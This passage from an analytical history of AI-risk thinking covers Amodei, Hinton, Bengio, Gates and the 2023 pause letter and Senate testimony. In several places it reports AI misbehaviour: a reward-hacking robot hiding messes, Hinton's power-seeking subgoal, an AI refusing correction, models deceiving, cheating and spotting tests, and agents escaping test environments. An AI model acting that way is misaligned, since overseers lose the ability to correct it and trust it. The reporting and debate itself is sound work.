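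He published this in November 2026, as head of a company that was asking for legislation. But the dates are plausible, and his concern may be older than he says, since he had read drafts of Altman's 2015 posts.

In 2016 Amodei wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and three others. Bostrom had reasoned about superintelligence in general, but *Concrete Problems* described how an ordinary cleaning robot could go wrong. The robot might knock over a vase because its goal rewards only cleaning, or cover a mess instead of removing it because it is rewarded for seeing no mess. It would also need to behave well when people are too busy to check all its work, experiment without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, and recognise when a new building differs from the one it trained in. Researchers could test solutions to these problems on existing machines without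 first agreeing on whether superintelligence was coming. Legg had wanted safety work to stay close to real systems for much the same reason.

Amodei joined OpenAI the same year and led work on its language models. There he saw evidence for Sutskever's bet on computing power. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Amodei and colleagues trained models of many sizes and measured their loss, a number that falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. With enough data and training, the loss $L$ for a model with $N$ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) followed

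$$L(N)=\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076},$$

where $N_c$ is a constant. A model ten times as large had a loss about 16% lower. That sounds modest, but the improvement kept coming over a vast range of sizes, so the researchers could predict roughly how good a larger model would be before paying to train it. GPT-3, which OpenAI released that year, had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2.

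A curve like this changes how people think about AGI timelines. Nobody can say when AGI will come if it depends on an unknown idea, but if it mostly requires bigger computers, people can estimate the date from how fast companies raise money and buy chips. Going from the curve to a date is still a large leap, because people can't tell from a lower loss which abilities a model will gain, or how low the loss would have to be for AGI.

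Amodei told Fortune (2023) that after GPT-2 and GPT-3, he and a group of colleagues believed more strongly than most people at OpenAI that adding computing power would keep improving the models almost indefinitely. They also believed that models needed something besides scale. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*, a profile based on more than two dozen interviews, describes his timeline as shorter than many others'. He didn't put dates in emails as Sutskever did, so we can't measure how much the scaling results changed his timeline. He thought safety was urgent because researchers could now forecast gains in capability but had no comparable forecast for control.

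### The effective altruism network

Amodei also lived among people who took the risk seriously. In 2016 he shared a house in San Francisco with Holden Karnofsky, according to AI Productivity's *Inside the Altman-Amodei Feud That Split AI Into Two Camps*. Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist foundation that announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. In the announcement, the foundation disclosed that Amodei and Christiano were its technical advisers, that both lived in Karnofsky's house, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Most of the foundation's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whom Altman had proposed as one of OpenAI's five governors.

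So a few friends, relatives and housemates were funding the work, advising the funder and doing the research. They had good reason to find one another when few others cared about the subject. But they had been persuading each other for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they were right than agreement among as many strangers would be. The group didn't approve of everything OpenAI did. Zilis reported in September 2017 that, according to Altman, "Holden was irked by the move to for-profit" and had hinted at a larger donation if OpenAI stayed a non-profit.

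The same circle helped fund Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, who had once written to Yudkowsky out of the blue, led its first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Relations later soured, and in November 2026 a headline on Fortune's *Anthropic* page described "an acrimonious breakup" between the company and the AI safety movement.

### Why Amodei's group left OpenAI

Amodei, his sister and about a dozen colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and started Anthropic. The usual explanation is that they thought OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety, and a later Fortune profile of Amodei gives this as part of their reason. Amodei gave a milder account in 2023, saying that his group shared two beliefs, one about scaling and one about what was needed besides scaling, and wanted to act on them together. He has also said that he couldn't trust OpenAI's leaders.

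A *Wall Street Journal* investigation carried by To Vima attributed the break to fights over power and credit as well as safety concerns. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach*, Dario Amodei tried to keep Brockman away from the language models and felt left out of important meetings, including one with Obama. Hvylya's *Shouting Matches and Power Plays* reports that in March 2020 Altman had the executives review each other in writing, and Brockman accused Daniela Amodei of abusing her power by creating bureaucracy. Later that year, according to eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry*, Altman accused the Amodeis of organising complaints about him to the board, in a meeting that ended in shouting. Dario Amodei said he would stay if he could report directly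 to the board and never work with Brockman again.

These outlets all draw on the same investigation, so they add no evidence beyond the *Journal*'s own sources, who were remembering a bitter quarrel between companies that now compete. The most revealing detail is that, as conditions for staying, Amodei asked for independence from two particular people, not for OpenAI to slow down or drop a product. He might have wanted this because he disliked them, or because he thought they would make the dangerous decisions.

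In one dispute, disagreement over who should control AGI was hard to separate from personal distrust. Brockman had raised the possibility of selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, and Amodei considered this close to treason and nearly resigned. Before he left, Amodei wrote a memo that distinguished market-oriented from public-interest AI companies and put the ideal mix at 25% market and 75% public interest, according to ChainCatcher.

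Anthropic's founders had to answer the same objection as OpenAI's, since they were adding another competitor. Amodei described his answer in 2026 as a "Race to the Top". A careful company publishes its safety methods and attracts people who want to work that way, and its rivals copy it to avoid losing recruits and customers. In terms of the inequality above, he thinks joining the race can make $\delta$ negative. As evidence, he says that when new employees told the companies they had turned down why they chose Anthropic, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice that had attracted them. He is the only source for this, and confirming it would require records from the other companies. He also concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

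## How Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio changed their minds

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic were worried about AGI before they began building it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio became worried only after decades of work on the neural networks behind systems like GPT-3. Both made AI risk a public cause in 2023, after using ChatGPT unsettled them. Hinton concluded that digital minds have a built-in advantage over biological ones. Bengio accepted that argument, but realising how soon such minds might arrive moved him most.

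### What Hinton said in 2015

Hinton was already gloomy about AI eight years before he left Google. *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, describes a conversation between the two men at a Royal Society conference in London. Hinton said he didn't expect AI to match people for decades, "no sooner than 2070". He also said he was "in the camp that is hopeless", because he thought political systems would use the technology to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research anyway, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

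The reporter then asked him whether people could control an AI. Hinton said that was like asking whether a child can control his parents. He said there was "not a good track record of less intelligent things controlling things of greater intelligence". The one exception he gave was a baby controlling its mother, which he attributed to biology.

In 2015 Hinton feared misuse and doubted that people could control a machine smarter than they were, but he didn't think the matter was urgent. *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023) reports that he used to think of his work as part of a project that might succeed a century later, after his death. He had also lived through a long period when pessimism about AI was reasonable. In the early 1970s the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that AI research had little chance of success. Hinton told Rothman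 that Lighthill was right if computers were going to get a thousand times faster, but not if they were going to get a billion times faster. He then calculated that the best AI hardware of 2023 could do in less than a second what a fast research computer would have done running continuously since 1985, a speedup of more than a billion times.

### How identical copies learn from one another

Another reason Hinton was calm was that he thought the brain was better than any computer model. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton said in May 2023, just after announcing he was leaving Google, that he had long believed this. He said he was leaving partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with ours.

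His argument starts from the way a neural network stores what it knows. All of its knowledge is in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its artificial neurons affect one another. Anyone who has the weights can load them onto a second computer, which then behaves exactly like the first. Hinton's next steps are these:

1. Run many identical copies of a network, and give each one different data.
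2. Each copy works out how it would change its weights to absorb what it has just seen.
3. The copies send one another these changes, and all of them adopt the average.
4. Every copy has now learned from all of the data, although it saw only a small part.

If the copies start with weights $w$, and copy $i$ wants to change them by $\Delta_i$, then after one exchange all $n$ copies have the weights

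$$w+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i .$$

Averaging works because the copies are identical, so the millionth weight does the same job in all of them. People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring. A teacher can only produce sentences, and the student has to adjust his own connections until he would say something similar.

The difference in speed is enormous. Bengio, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, gives the rate of spoken language as 39 bits per second, so a sentence that takes two and a half seconds to say carries about a hundred bits. In a remark on CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton reckons that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits each time they average. That is as much as ten billion sentences, and saying them aloud would take

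$$\frac{10^{12}\text{ bits}}{39\text{ bits per second}}\approx 2.6\times10^{10}\text{ seconds}\approx 800\text{ years}.$$

If the copies did this once an hour, they would share information about seven million times as fast as people talk. Hinton similarly puts the advantage at "millions of times" in the abstract of his *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* for the University of Bristol.

The comparison somewhat overstates the machines' advantage. Much of what the copies learn will overlap, so a trillion transmitted bits contain less than a trillion bits of new knowledge. A sentence can also convey more than its hundred bits, because the listener already knows a great deal about the world. But the gap is so wide that these corrections don't close it. If only one bit in a thousand were new to a copy, the exchange would still convey as much as almost ten months of non-stop talking. A more serious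 limit is that the chatbots of 2023 shared what they learned this way only in training. Their developers trained them once and then released them, so what one copy learned from a customer one day was not available to the others the next.

Hinton had spent his last few years at Google on machines without this advantage. He wanted to build chips that learn by changing their own electrical conductance, so that the knowledge would be part of the hardware, as it is in a brain. Rothman reports his estimate that such a machine might need thirty watts instead of a megawatt. But nobody could copy its weights. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023) explains that no two analog chips are quite the same and each learns to exploit its own quirks, so what it has learned is useless on another chip and is lost when the hardware fails. Hinton called this "mortal computing".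 He told Rothman that the machines "would have to go to school". A new machine could learn only by imitating an older one's answers, which is slow.

In 2023 Hinton was still describing it as something nobody had managed ("If you could do it, it would be amazing"). By then he had come to think, with regret, that digital intelligence might be more powerful. He had probably learned how valuable copying is by spending years trying to do without it.

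ChatGPT's performance also impressed Hinton. Rothman reports that when Fox News asked him for an interview, Hinton thought of replying "Fox News is an oxy moron" and asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. It replied that the sentence implied Fox News was fake news. When he pointed out the space before "moron", it added that this made Fox News addictive, like the drug OxyContin. Hinton was astonished. He argues that a system can't become really good at predicting the next word without understanding what people are saying. That is a good argument about a perfect predictor, but a merely good predictor might need less understanding. He also told the May 2023 conference that models have far fewer connections than a brain but know about a thousand times as much as any person. There is no unit for measuring knowledge, so the figure is only an impression, but it shows how far he had moved from thinking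 the brain was better.

### Why faster learning isn't a motive

The argument from shared weights is a reason to expect digital systems to overtake people, but it doesn't show that they would want anything, let alone power. A network could learn from a million copies of itself and still only answer questions.

Hinton knows this and fills the gap with a separate premise. He told Rothman that a useful system has to be able to create its own subgoals, and that "get more control" is a subgoal that helps with almost any goal. This is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, so it is open to all the same objections. LeCun, for example, told Rothman that wanting to dominate has to do with testosterone, not intelligence. Rothman's own answer to LeCun was that the spiders at Hinton's cottage had covered his windows with webs without wanting to dominate.

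Confidence in the first half of Hinton's case doesn't justify confidence in the second. The numbers about bits are close to engineering facts, whereas the claim about control is a prediction about machines that nobody has built. Copying also has some advantages for safety. If developers find a dangerous fault in one copy, they know that all the others have it and can correct them all at once, which isn't possible with people. But a fault shared by a million copies can do damage in all of them before anyone finds it.

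### Bengio before and after ChatGPT

The main evidence for Bengio's earlier view is essays he wrote in 2023, after he had changed his mind, so they deserve more caution than remarks a journalist recorded in 2015. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions*, he says he didn't think about harmful uses for most of his career, which began in 1986, because his results seemed so far from human abilities. He considered human-level AI plausible but "decades to centuries away". In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, from the same year, he puts his old estimate at 20 to 100 years. The two estimates differ somewhat, which suggests they reflect a loose impression more than a forecast.

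When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by how well it used language. He divides thinking into "system 1", quick intuition, and "system 2", deliberate reasoning. He had argued in his papers that neural networks lacked some ingredients for system 2, and his research programme was to find them. Then GPT-4 came out and was plainly better at reasoning, probably because of more computing power and more or better training rather than any new principle.

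That changed his timeline in two ways. If scale alone was closing the gap, the field might not need the missing ideas. If it did need them, people were already working on them, including Bengio, who had spent more than two years on a method that he thought might work. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. (In the *FAQ* he gives the same range for superhuman AI, with 95% confidence.)

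A sceptic in the *FAQ* objects that researchers often overcome one obstacle only to find another. Bengio agrees that this may happen again, but says nobody can be sure it will, and that deciding what to do requires less proof than deciding what to believe. He gives the example of the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, who in 1939 both wanted to be cautious about the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi put the chance at about 10% and thought the cautious thing was to play it down. Szilard thought the cautious thing was to assume it would happen and prepare.

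Bengio also broke the risk into four probabilities and asked readers to supply their own numbers. $P_A$ is the chance that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a medium-sized company could afford. Given such an AI, $P_B$ is the chance that someone deliberately tells it to do something catastrophic, and $P_C$ is the chance that someone makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. $P_D$ is the chance that existing defences protect us anyway. The risk is then roughly

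$$P_A\times\bigl(1-(1-P_B)(1-P_C)\bigr)\times(1-P_D).$$

With made-up values of 50% for the first three and 80% for the defences, this comes to 7.5%. If LeCun is right and no AI ever becomes dangerously misaligned, $P_C$ falls to zero, but the risk falls only to 5%, because some people would still give the machine terrible instructions. Bengio's case therefore depends less than Hinton's on whether machines would seek power.

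The formula also explains why Bengio wants to restrict access. If a million people have such a system, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it to cause a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 63%. With a thousand users, the chance is 0.1%. This calculation assumes that the people who keep access are no more dangerous than the rest. Someone who fears governments or companies more than lone fanatics would dispute that assumption.

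Hinton influenced Bengio as well. On 25 May 2023, Hinton gave a talk in Cambridge, which CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) lists as "Two Paths to Intelligence". Bengio credits the talk with explaining why human-level AI would automatically become superhuman. Their agreement, at least on that point, is therefore weaker evidence than two independent judgements would be. Bengio had his own reasons for his view on timelines, and before the talk he had already signed a public letter asking for caution.

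### Bengio's account of what had held him back

Bengio also wrote that he had a 20-month-old grandchild whom he loved very much, and that he couldn't dismiss the possibility of a catastrophe that might harm the boy. His point was that his feelings had affected which evidence he was willing to look at, and that before 2023 they had made him less open to evidence of the risks.

By his account, the obstacle was that researchers want to think of themselves as good people doing useful work. It is painful to consider that the work may be "greatly destructive", so people brush the thought aside or find a reassuring argument. (The BBC ran a headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio says he never said that, only that it was emotionally challenging for people who had built their identity around bringing something good to the world.)

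Bengio knew the arguments about misaligned AI before he changed his mind, so ignorance of them does not explain his earlier view. He read and evaluated Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019. He says he understood its arguments "intellectually" but had not taken in what they meant for him and his career. He still believed that AI research was on a good course and that existential risk would matter only in a distant future. In the *FAQ* he says he had been interested in "the topic" for about a decade, but the examples he gives are mostly discrimination and the concentration of power. He helped produce the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI in 2017 and 2018, and later led an international working group on the same theme.

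This record fits his account. He took up harms that laws and better practice could reduce while his research continued, but set aside the one that called the research itself into question.

But a simpler explanation is that he thought AGI was far away. Someone who expects it in a hundred years can read Russell, agree with him completely, and still reasonably continue their work. He became worried when ChatGPT shortened his timeline. This would explain both his earlier calm and his later alarm without a hidden motive. Most of the field had similar timelines, including researchers with much less of their identity at stake.

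The two explanations are compatible, because a long timeline can be so reassuring that nobody examines it closely. For more than a decade, Legg had been predicting human-level AI by about 2028, and Sutskever had told Musk in 2017 that it might come within eight years, so it was possible to read the evidence differently. ChatGPT explains well enough why Bengio changed his mind in 2023. The psychological barrier may explain why he hadn't checked the timeline before, but only he could know that, and he admits that his thinking is probably still biased.

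Bengio later described the barrier more harshly. In an October 2026 essay for the newsletter Transformer, Bengio (2026) wrote that he had "minimized the arguments" of colleagues and fallen into "motivated reasoning", believing what he had to believe to keep doing work he loved. He was urging employees of the leading AI companies to resign, so his confession also suggested that they might be fooling themselves in the same way. His 2023 account is better evidence of what happened because it is closer to the events and less useful to a campaign.

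Hinton's case shows that the barrier isn't universal, because he had faced the moral problem and done the research anyway. In 2015 he told Bostrom that he expected governments to abuse AI, and that he was carrying on because discovery was too sweet. Motivated reasoning can also affect people who warn about AI, once their reputations depend on the danger being real. Bengio made this point in 2023, when he asked people on both sides, himself included, to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

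### Hinton's probabilities and his deadline

Hinton's tone has varied more than his figures. *Are We Doomed?* (Galchen, 2024) describes a lecture he gave to students in Chicago in January 2024, where he was cheerful and apparently certain that everything would go terribly wrong. "And now I'm going to die before the end," he told them. That June he gave the estimate he usually kept to himself, which was above 50%. Eleftheros Typos' *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that in December a BBC radio presenter asked him whether he had revised his estimate. "Not particularly," he said, and gave 10% to 20%. When the presenter remarked that the odds seemed to be rising, he agreed that, if anything, they were.

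According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026), that estimate was for human extinction within thirty years. In September 2026, days after Coxon's resignation, the BBC's *Newsnight* asked him about a more than 10% chance of extinction within ten years. He answered that 10% "seems not an unreasonable estimate to me" and that it would be very foolish to assume the risk was only 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*

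Though the percentages look alike, the second claim is more alarming. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance in ten years would grow over thirty years to

$$1-0.9^3\approx 27\%.$$

That is above the top of his 2024 range. It is weak evidence that his estimate had risen, because the interviewer supplied the number and Hinton added that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate.

His timeline has shortened more clearly. Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026) reports that he said in the same interview that he used to expect AI to overtake people in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now thought it might take ten or less. His 2015 remark supports this account and suggests that he has understated the change, because the earliest date he gave then was 2070, 55 years away.

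On 16 September 2026 (Fourlis, 2026, *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*), Hinton briefed members of Congress behind closed doors at the invitation of Senator Bernie Sanders. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), drawing on NBC News, reports that he gave them "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act. This was a deadline for legislation, not a prediction of catastrophe within twelve months. He told reporters afterwards that "we need to slow down" and that AI was now designing better AI and would get out of control unless people did something.

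Hinton changed his view of how to respond to AI risk. In May 2023 he said that stopping AI development might be rational but that it was naive to expect it to happen, because nobody can stop Google from competing with Microsoft, or the United States from competing with China. He had no solution except that people should get together and think hard. By December 2024 he was calling for government regulation, which he said was the only thing that could make large companies spend more on safety.

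Other people's forecasts have begun to frighten Hinton too. In November 2026, Paul Christiano said at a Toronto lecture series named after Hinton that there was a high risk of AI taking control within three years. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, Hinton called it "terrifying" to hear that this could happen in the next 18 months, and said he would tell a group of government leaders. He met the leaders of the European Union in Dublin on 13 November. The headline of NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı* (2026) then attributed the three-year warning to Hinton, although the article itself correctly attributes it to Christiano.

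Hinton doesn't call himself a doomer. 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026) reports that he told the *Guardian* AI could still bring a bright future, though humanity might turn out to have been better off without it. He expected a "Chernobyl" that year or the next, such as a worldwide power cut or a week-long collapse of the payment system, and thought it might bring political leaders to their senses. He also said he thought Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg understood the risks and didn't care, because they wanted money. The emails and testimony in the OpenAI case don't support such a simple judgment of Altman or Musk.

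### A mother and a scientist

Hinton and Bengio have each proposed a way to make powerful AI safe, and their designs are close to opposites.

At the Ai4 conference, Hinton said that trying to keep AI submissive would fail because the systems will be much smarter than people and will find ways around the rules. He suggested building in "maternal instincts" instead. According to Madata's *Ο «νονός» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης προτείνει «μητρικά ένστικτα» για την αποφυγή αφανισμού*, he called a mother and her baby the only model we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. He had mentioned the same example in passing at the Royal Society in 2015.

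Under Hinton's proposal, people would lose control of AI in the ordinary sense and depend entirely on its affection. A baby can make its mother get up at night, but she decides where it lives and what it eats. Hinton argues that most of these machines wouldn't want to remove their own maternal instinct, since they wouldn't want us to die. This is Bostrom's point about agents preserving their goals, which is usually raised as a worry, but Hinton uses it as reassurance. But by the same reasoning, if developers got the instinct slightly wrong, the machine would refuse to let them correct it.

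Hinton concedes that nobody knows how to build such an instinct, and IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes that the idea remained theoretical. He was still recommending it in October 2026 at a festival in Tenerife, where he was asked whether he feared the future of AI and said, "Yes, because I have children."

Bengio wants an AI that has no goals. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build what he calls Scientist AI. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) describes it as a system designed to understand the world and give honest, probabilistic answers, with no incentive to please or persuade anyone. It could speed up research and monitor more powerful systems. People would ask Scientist AI, which has no stake in the answer, whether an AI agent's plan is safe, instead of asking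 the agent itself.

There are two good objections to Scientist AI. Bengio himself warned in 2023 that people could cheaply turn a dialogue system into an agent that pursues goals on the internet, as the program AutoGPT had already shown. Somebody could do the same to Scientist AI, so its safety would depend on who had access to it. Bengio accepts this and says the method also needs strong governance. The other objection comes from Bostrom, who told the New Yorker in 2015 that it wasn't clear that a machine which only answers questions would be safer, since "there might be agent-like processes within it". LawZero would have to show that its training doesn't produce such processes.

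### How Bengio's optimism split in two

LawZero has made Bengio much more hopeful. In a January 2026 interview with *Fortune*, which HotNews.ro's *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume* summarises, he said that three years earlier he had felt desperate and had no idea how to solve the problem. He said his confidence had since grown "by a big margin", through a series of ideas rather than one discovery.

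Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, spoke to Transformer before the report's second edition appeared in February 2026 (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). He said that several concerns had been only theoretical until the past year, but that researchers had now seen early signs of models deceiving, cheating and recognising when they were being tested. AI capabilities, he added, were improving much faster than the means of managing them. The growing evidence made him hopeful, because he expected it to push governments to cooperate.

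That hope did not last the year. AI agents escaped their test environments over the summer, and on 11 September Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that some of their actions would count as crimes if a person had done them. Five days later AFP (2026) quoted him saying, "We're losing control." In his October essay he wrote that he didn't believe governments were on track to regulate the companies in time, even though the companies were asking for regulation, but also that he had "never been more confident" about the prospects of developing AI that people can keep under control.

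These statements are consistent if they answer separate questions. Bengio has become more confident that somebody could build safe AI, but less confident that the leading companies will wait for it. A working method would be useless if it arrived two years after an uncontrollable superintelligence, so he could be very encouraged by his own research and still give CBS News the warning in November that became its headline, *We're racing towards huge dangers* (2026).

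Bengio's technical confidence needs the same scrutiny as anyone else's. He wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work and that he planned to raise billions more, so he now has a reason to say the method will succeed. He rejects each company's claim that it alone would use AI morally, but he also describes LawZero's path as "more certain" than theirs. He deserves the benefit of the doubt more than a company does, because LawZero has no shareholders and isn't trying to release the most capable agent. But Altman and Musk said much the same about OpenAI in 2015, before it needed billions of dollars.

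## The public warnings of 2023

Hinton and Bengio changed their minds about AI risk after using ChatGPT, which was open to the public. Bill Gates saw the more capable GPT-4 in private months before ChatGPT came out, but it hardly changed what he said about the risk.

### What OpenAI showed Bill Gates

Gates had been meeting the OpenAI team since 2016. He recalls in *The Age of AI has Begun* that in mid-2022 he challenged them to train a model to pass an Advanced Placement biology exam, which American pupils take for university credit. The model had to answer questions it hadn't been specifically trained for. He expected this to take two or three years, but they were ready by September.

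The model, an early GPT-4, got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right and wrote answers to six open ones. An outside expert gave it the top mark. Then they asked it what to say to a father with a sick child, and Gates thought the reply was probably better than most people in the room could have given. (Business Insider's *The most stunning demo I've ever seen in my life* (2023) dates the demonstration to August. Either month roughly fits Altman's later statement that OpenAI tested GPT-4 for more than six months before its release in March 2023.)

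A model's exam score is hard to interpret when outsiders don't know what is in its training data. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, told the Senate in May 2023 that the more of a test appears in the training data, the less the score reveals. Gates had asked for unfamiliar questions, but he had to take OpenAI's word that they weren't in the training data.

In a March 2023 essay, Gates called OpenAI's GPT the most important advance in technology since the graphical user interface. But he also wrote that the danger of AI running out of control was "no more urgent today" than a few months earlier. He thought the recent breakthroughs had not brought the field substantially closer to an AI that sets its own goals, which he said might be a decade or a century away. He named three books that had shaped his thinking: Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Tegmark's *Life 3.0*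 and Jeff Hawkins's *A Thousand Brains*. He said he didn't agree with everything in them, and that their authors didn't agree with each other.

ControlAI's list of quotations includes Gates's question about whether a machine might stop caring about us but leaves out his answer. He signed the extinction statement that May. Six weeks later he published a post titled "The risks of AI are real but manageable", which, according to WRAL TechWire (2023), focused on present or near-term dangers such as deepfakes and job losses. *What Bill Gates Thinks About the Risks From AI* (Henshall, 2023) quotes him calling the future of AI "not as grim as some people think".

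OpenAI's models astonished both Gates and Bengio. Bengio came to suspect that more computing power might be enough to reach human-level AI. Gates still thought something essential was missing, so GPT-4 made AI seem more useful to him but not much more dangerous.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and for governments to impose it if the companies didn't agree quickly.

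During the pause, the companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outsiders would audit compliance. The rules were meant to ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Other AI research could continue, and existing products could stay on sale.

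"Pause Giant AI Experiments" cited a recent OpenAI statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced projects to agree to limit how fast they increased computing power. The letter added, "We agree. That point is now."

More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when the news broke on 29 March (Fortune, 2023), and by 5 May it had 27,565 signatures. The signatories included Musk, Bengio, Russell, Tallinn, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, three DeepMind researchers and the head of Stability AI, a smaller AI company. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign.

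The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that the institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and others. It says the remaining signatories, including Musk, first saw the letter when they were asked to sign it. It also admits that someone maliciously added false names, and that not every real signatory agreed with the whole letter. Marcus told the Senate that he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally". He wanted to stop the release of systems to 100 million people without outside review.

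### Altman's testimony

On 16 May Altman testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee. Senator Josh Hawley said the hearing couldn't have happened a year earlier, because the technology hadn't yet reached public attention. The U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) is the full record.

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for specific rules. Altman gave three:

1. A new agency would license any project above a certain level of capability, and could take the licence away.
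2. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, including a test of whether they could copy themselves and escape.
3. Independent experts would check the results.

He wanted to require licences for systems approaching AGI, but didn't think the models of 2023 needed them. He said the easiest threshold to set would be the amount of computing power used in training, but he preferred one based on dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents.

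Altman was much less specific about the danger itself. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman didn't correct him, but talked about jobs and said people should think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". Marcus then told the senators that he didn't think unemployment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what was. Altman answered that he feared the industry could "cause significant harm to the world".

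In a January interview Altman had described the bad case as "lights out for all of us", and two weeks after the Senate hearing he signed a statement that used the word "extinction". The interview is more informative than his sworn testimony, which would usually deserve more weight, because at the hearing he may have been following the senators' agenda, which was mostly elections, copyright and jobs. Near the end he did say that they also needed to discuss much more capable systems, which were "maybe not super far" away. Marcus, who had criticised OpenAI that morning, added that Altman's sincerity about his fears was obvious to someone sitting next to him.

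Hawley asked Altman whether he would pause. Altman said the letter had the wrong frame, and that audits and safety standards mattered, not "a calendar-clock pause". He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to in the next six months.

The pause that the letter requested on 22 March would have ended, at the earliest, on 22 September. The six months in which Altman said OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 ran to mid-November. If he was telling the truth, endorsing the letter would not have delayed GPT-5. It would still have limited him, because without a pause OpenAI was free to change its plans or to train a model between GPT-4 and GPT-5. He therefore seems to have objected more to the principle, or to outsiders setting the schedule, than to the six months themselves.

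### The extinction statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the 22-word statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Sutskever, Gates and Bengio signed it, as did Hinton, who had left Google that month. Musk's name was not on it at launch, and LeCun and Zuckerberg didn't sign.

| | Pause letter, March | Altman's testimony, 16 May | Extinction statement, 30 May |
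|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Propaganda, lost jobs, machines that replace people, loss of control | "Significant harm to the world", with manipulation and biological agents as examples | Extinction |
| Request to companies | Stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | Test models and accept outside audits | None |
| Request to governments | Impose the pause if companies refuse; create regulators and liability | Create a licensing agency and safety standards | Treat the risk as a priority |
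| When to stop | Immediately | When a model fails a test or its developer loses its licence | Not stated |
| Binding on the signers or speaker | No | No | No |

The requests get smaller from left to right, and the three laboratory heads are absent from the first column but present in the last. To get their agreement, a statement had to leave out what to do. The statement in the last column was still useful because it made extinction hard to dismiss as a worry of outsiders. But Gates could sign it while still thinking the problem wasn't urgent.

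### Why the laboratory heads didn't endorse a pause

Altman opposed the pause even though the letter proposed stopping all his rivals at the same time, by law if necessary, which would have removed most of the competitive pressure. He told the Senate he expected OpenAI would at times find something it didn't understand and really need to pause, but that it had seen no such thing yet. His testimony doesn't fit the belief of the letter's organisers that the laboratories privately wanted a pause and that competition prevented it.

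His first objection was that nobody had said what would happen after six months. The letter's plan was to have shared safety rules by then, but the institute conceded that the work would take longer. The letter also set a standard of safety "beyond a reasonable doubt", which no laboratory could then have met, so a developer could reasonably suspect that the pause would never end.

He also argued for gradual release. He said that building a very powerful system in secret and then "dropping it on the world all at once" would go badly, whereas releasing weak systems lets people discover the problems early. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he added that people and institutions need time to adjust, and that OpenAI had let the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded, test GPT-4's ability to act on its own. The argument for gradual release is a good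 reason to release GPT-4 but a poor reason to train its successor soon, because a pause would have left GPT-4 in use and given everyone longer to adjust to it.

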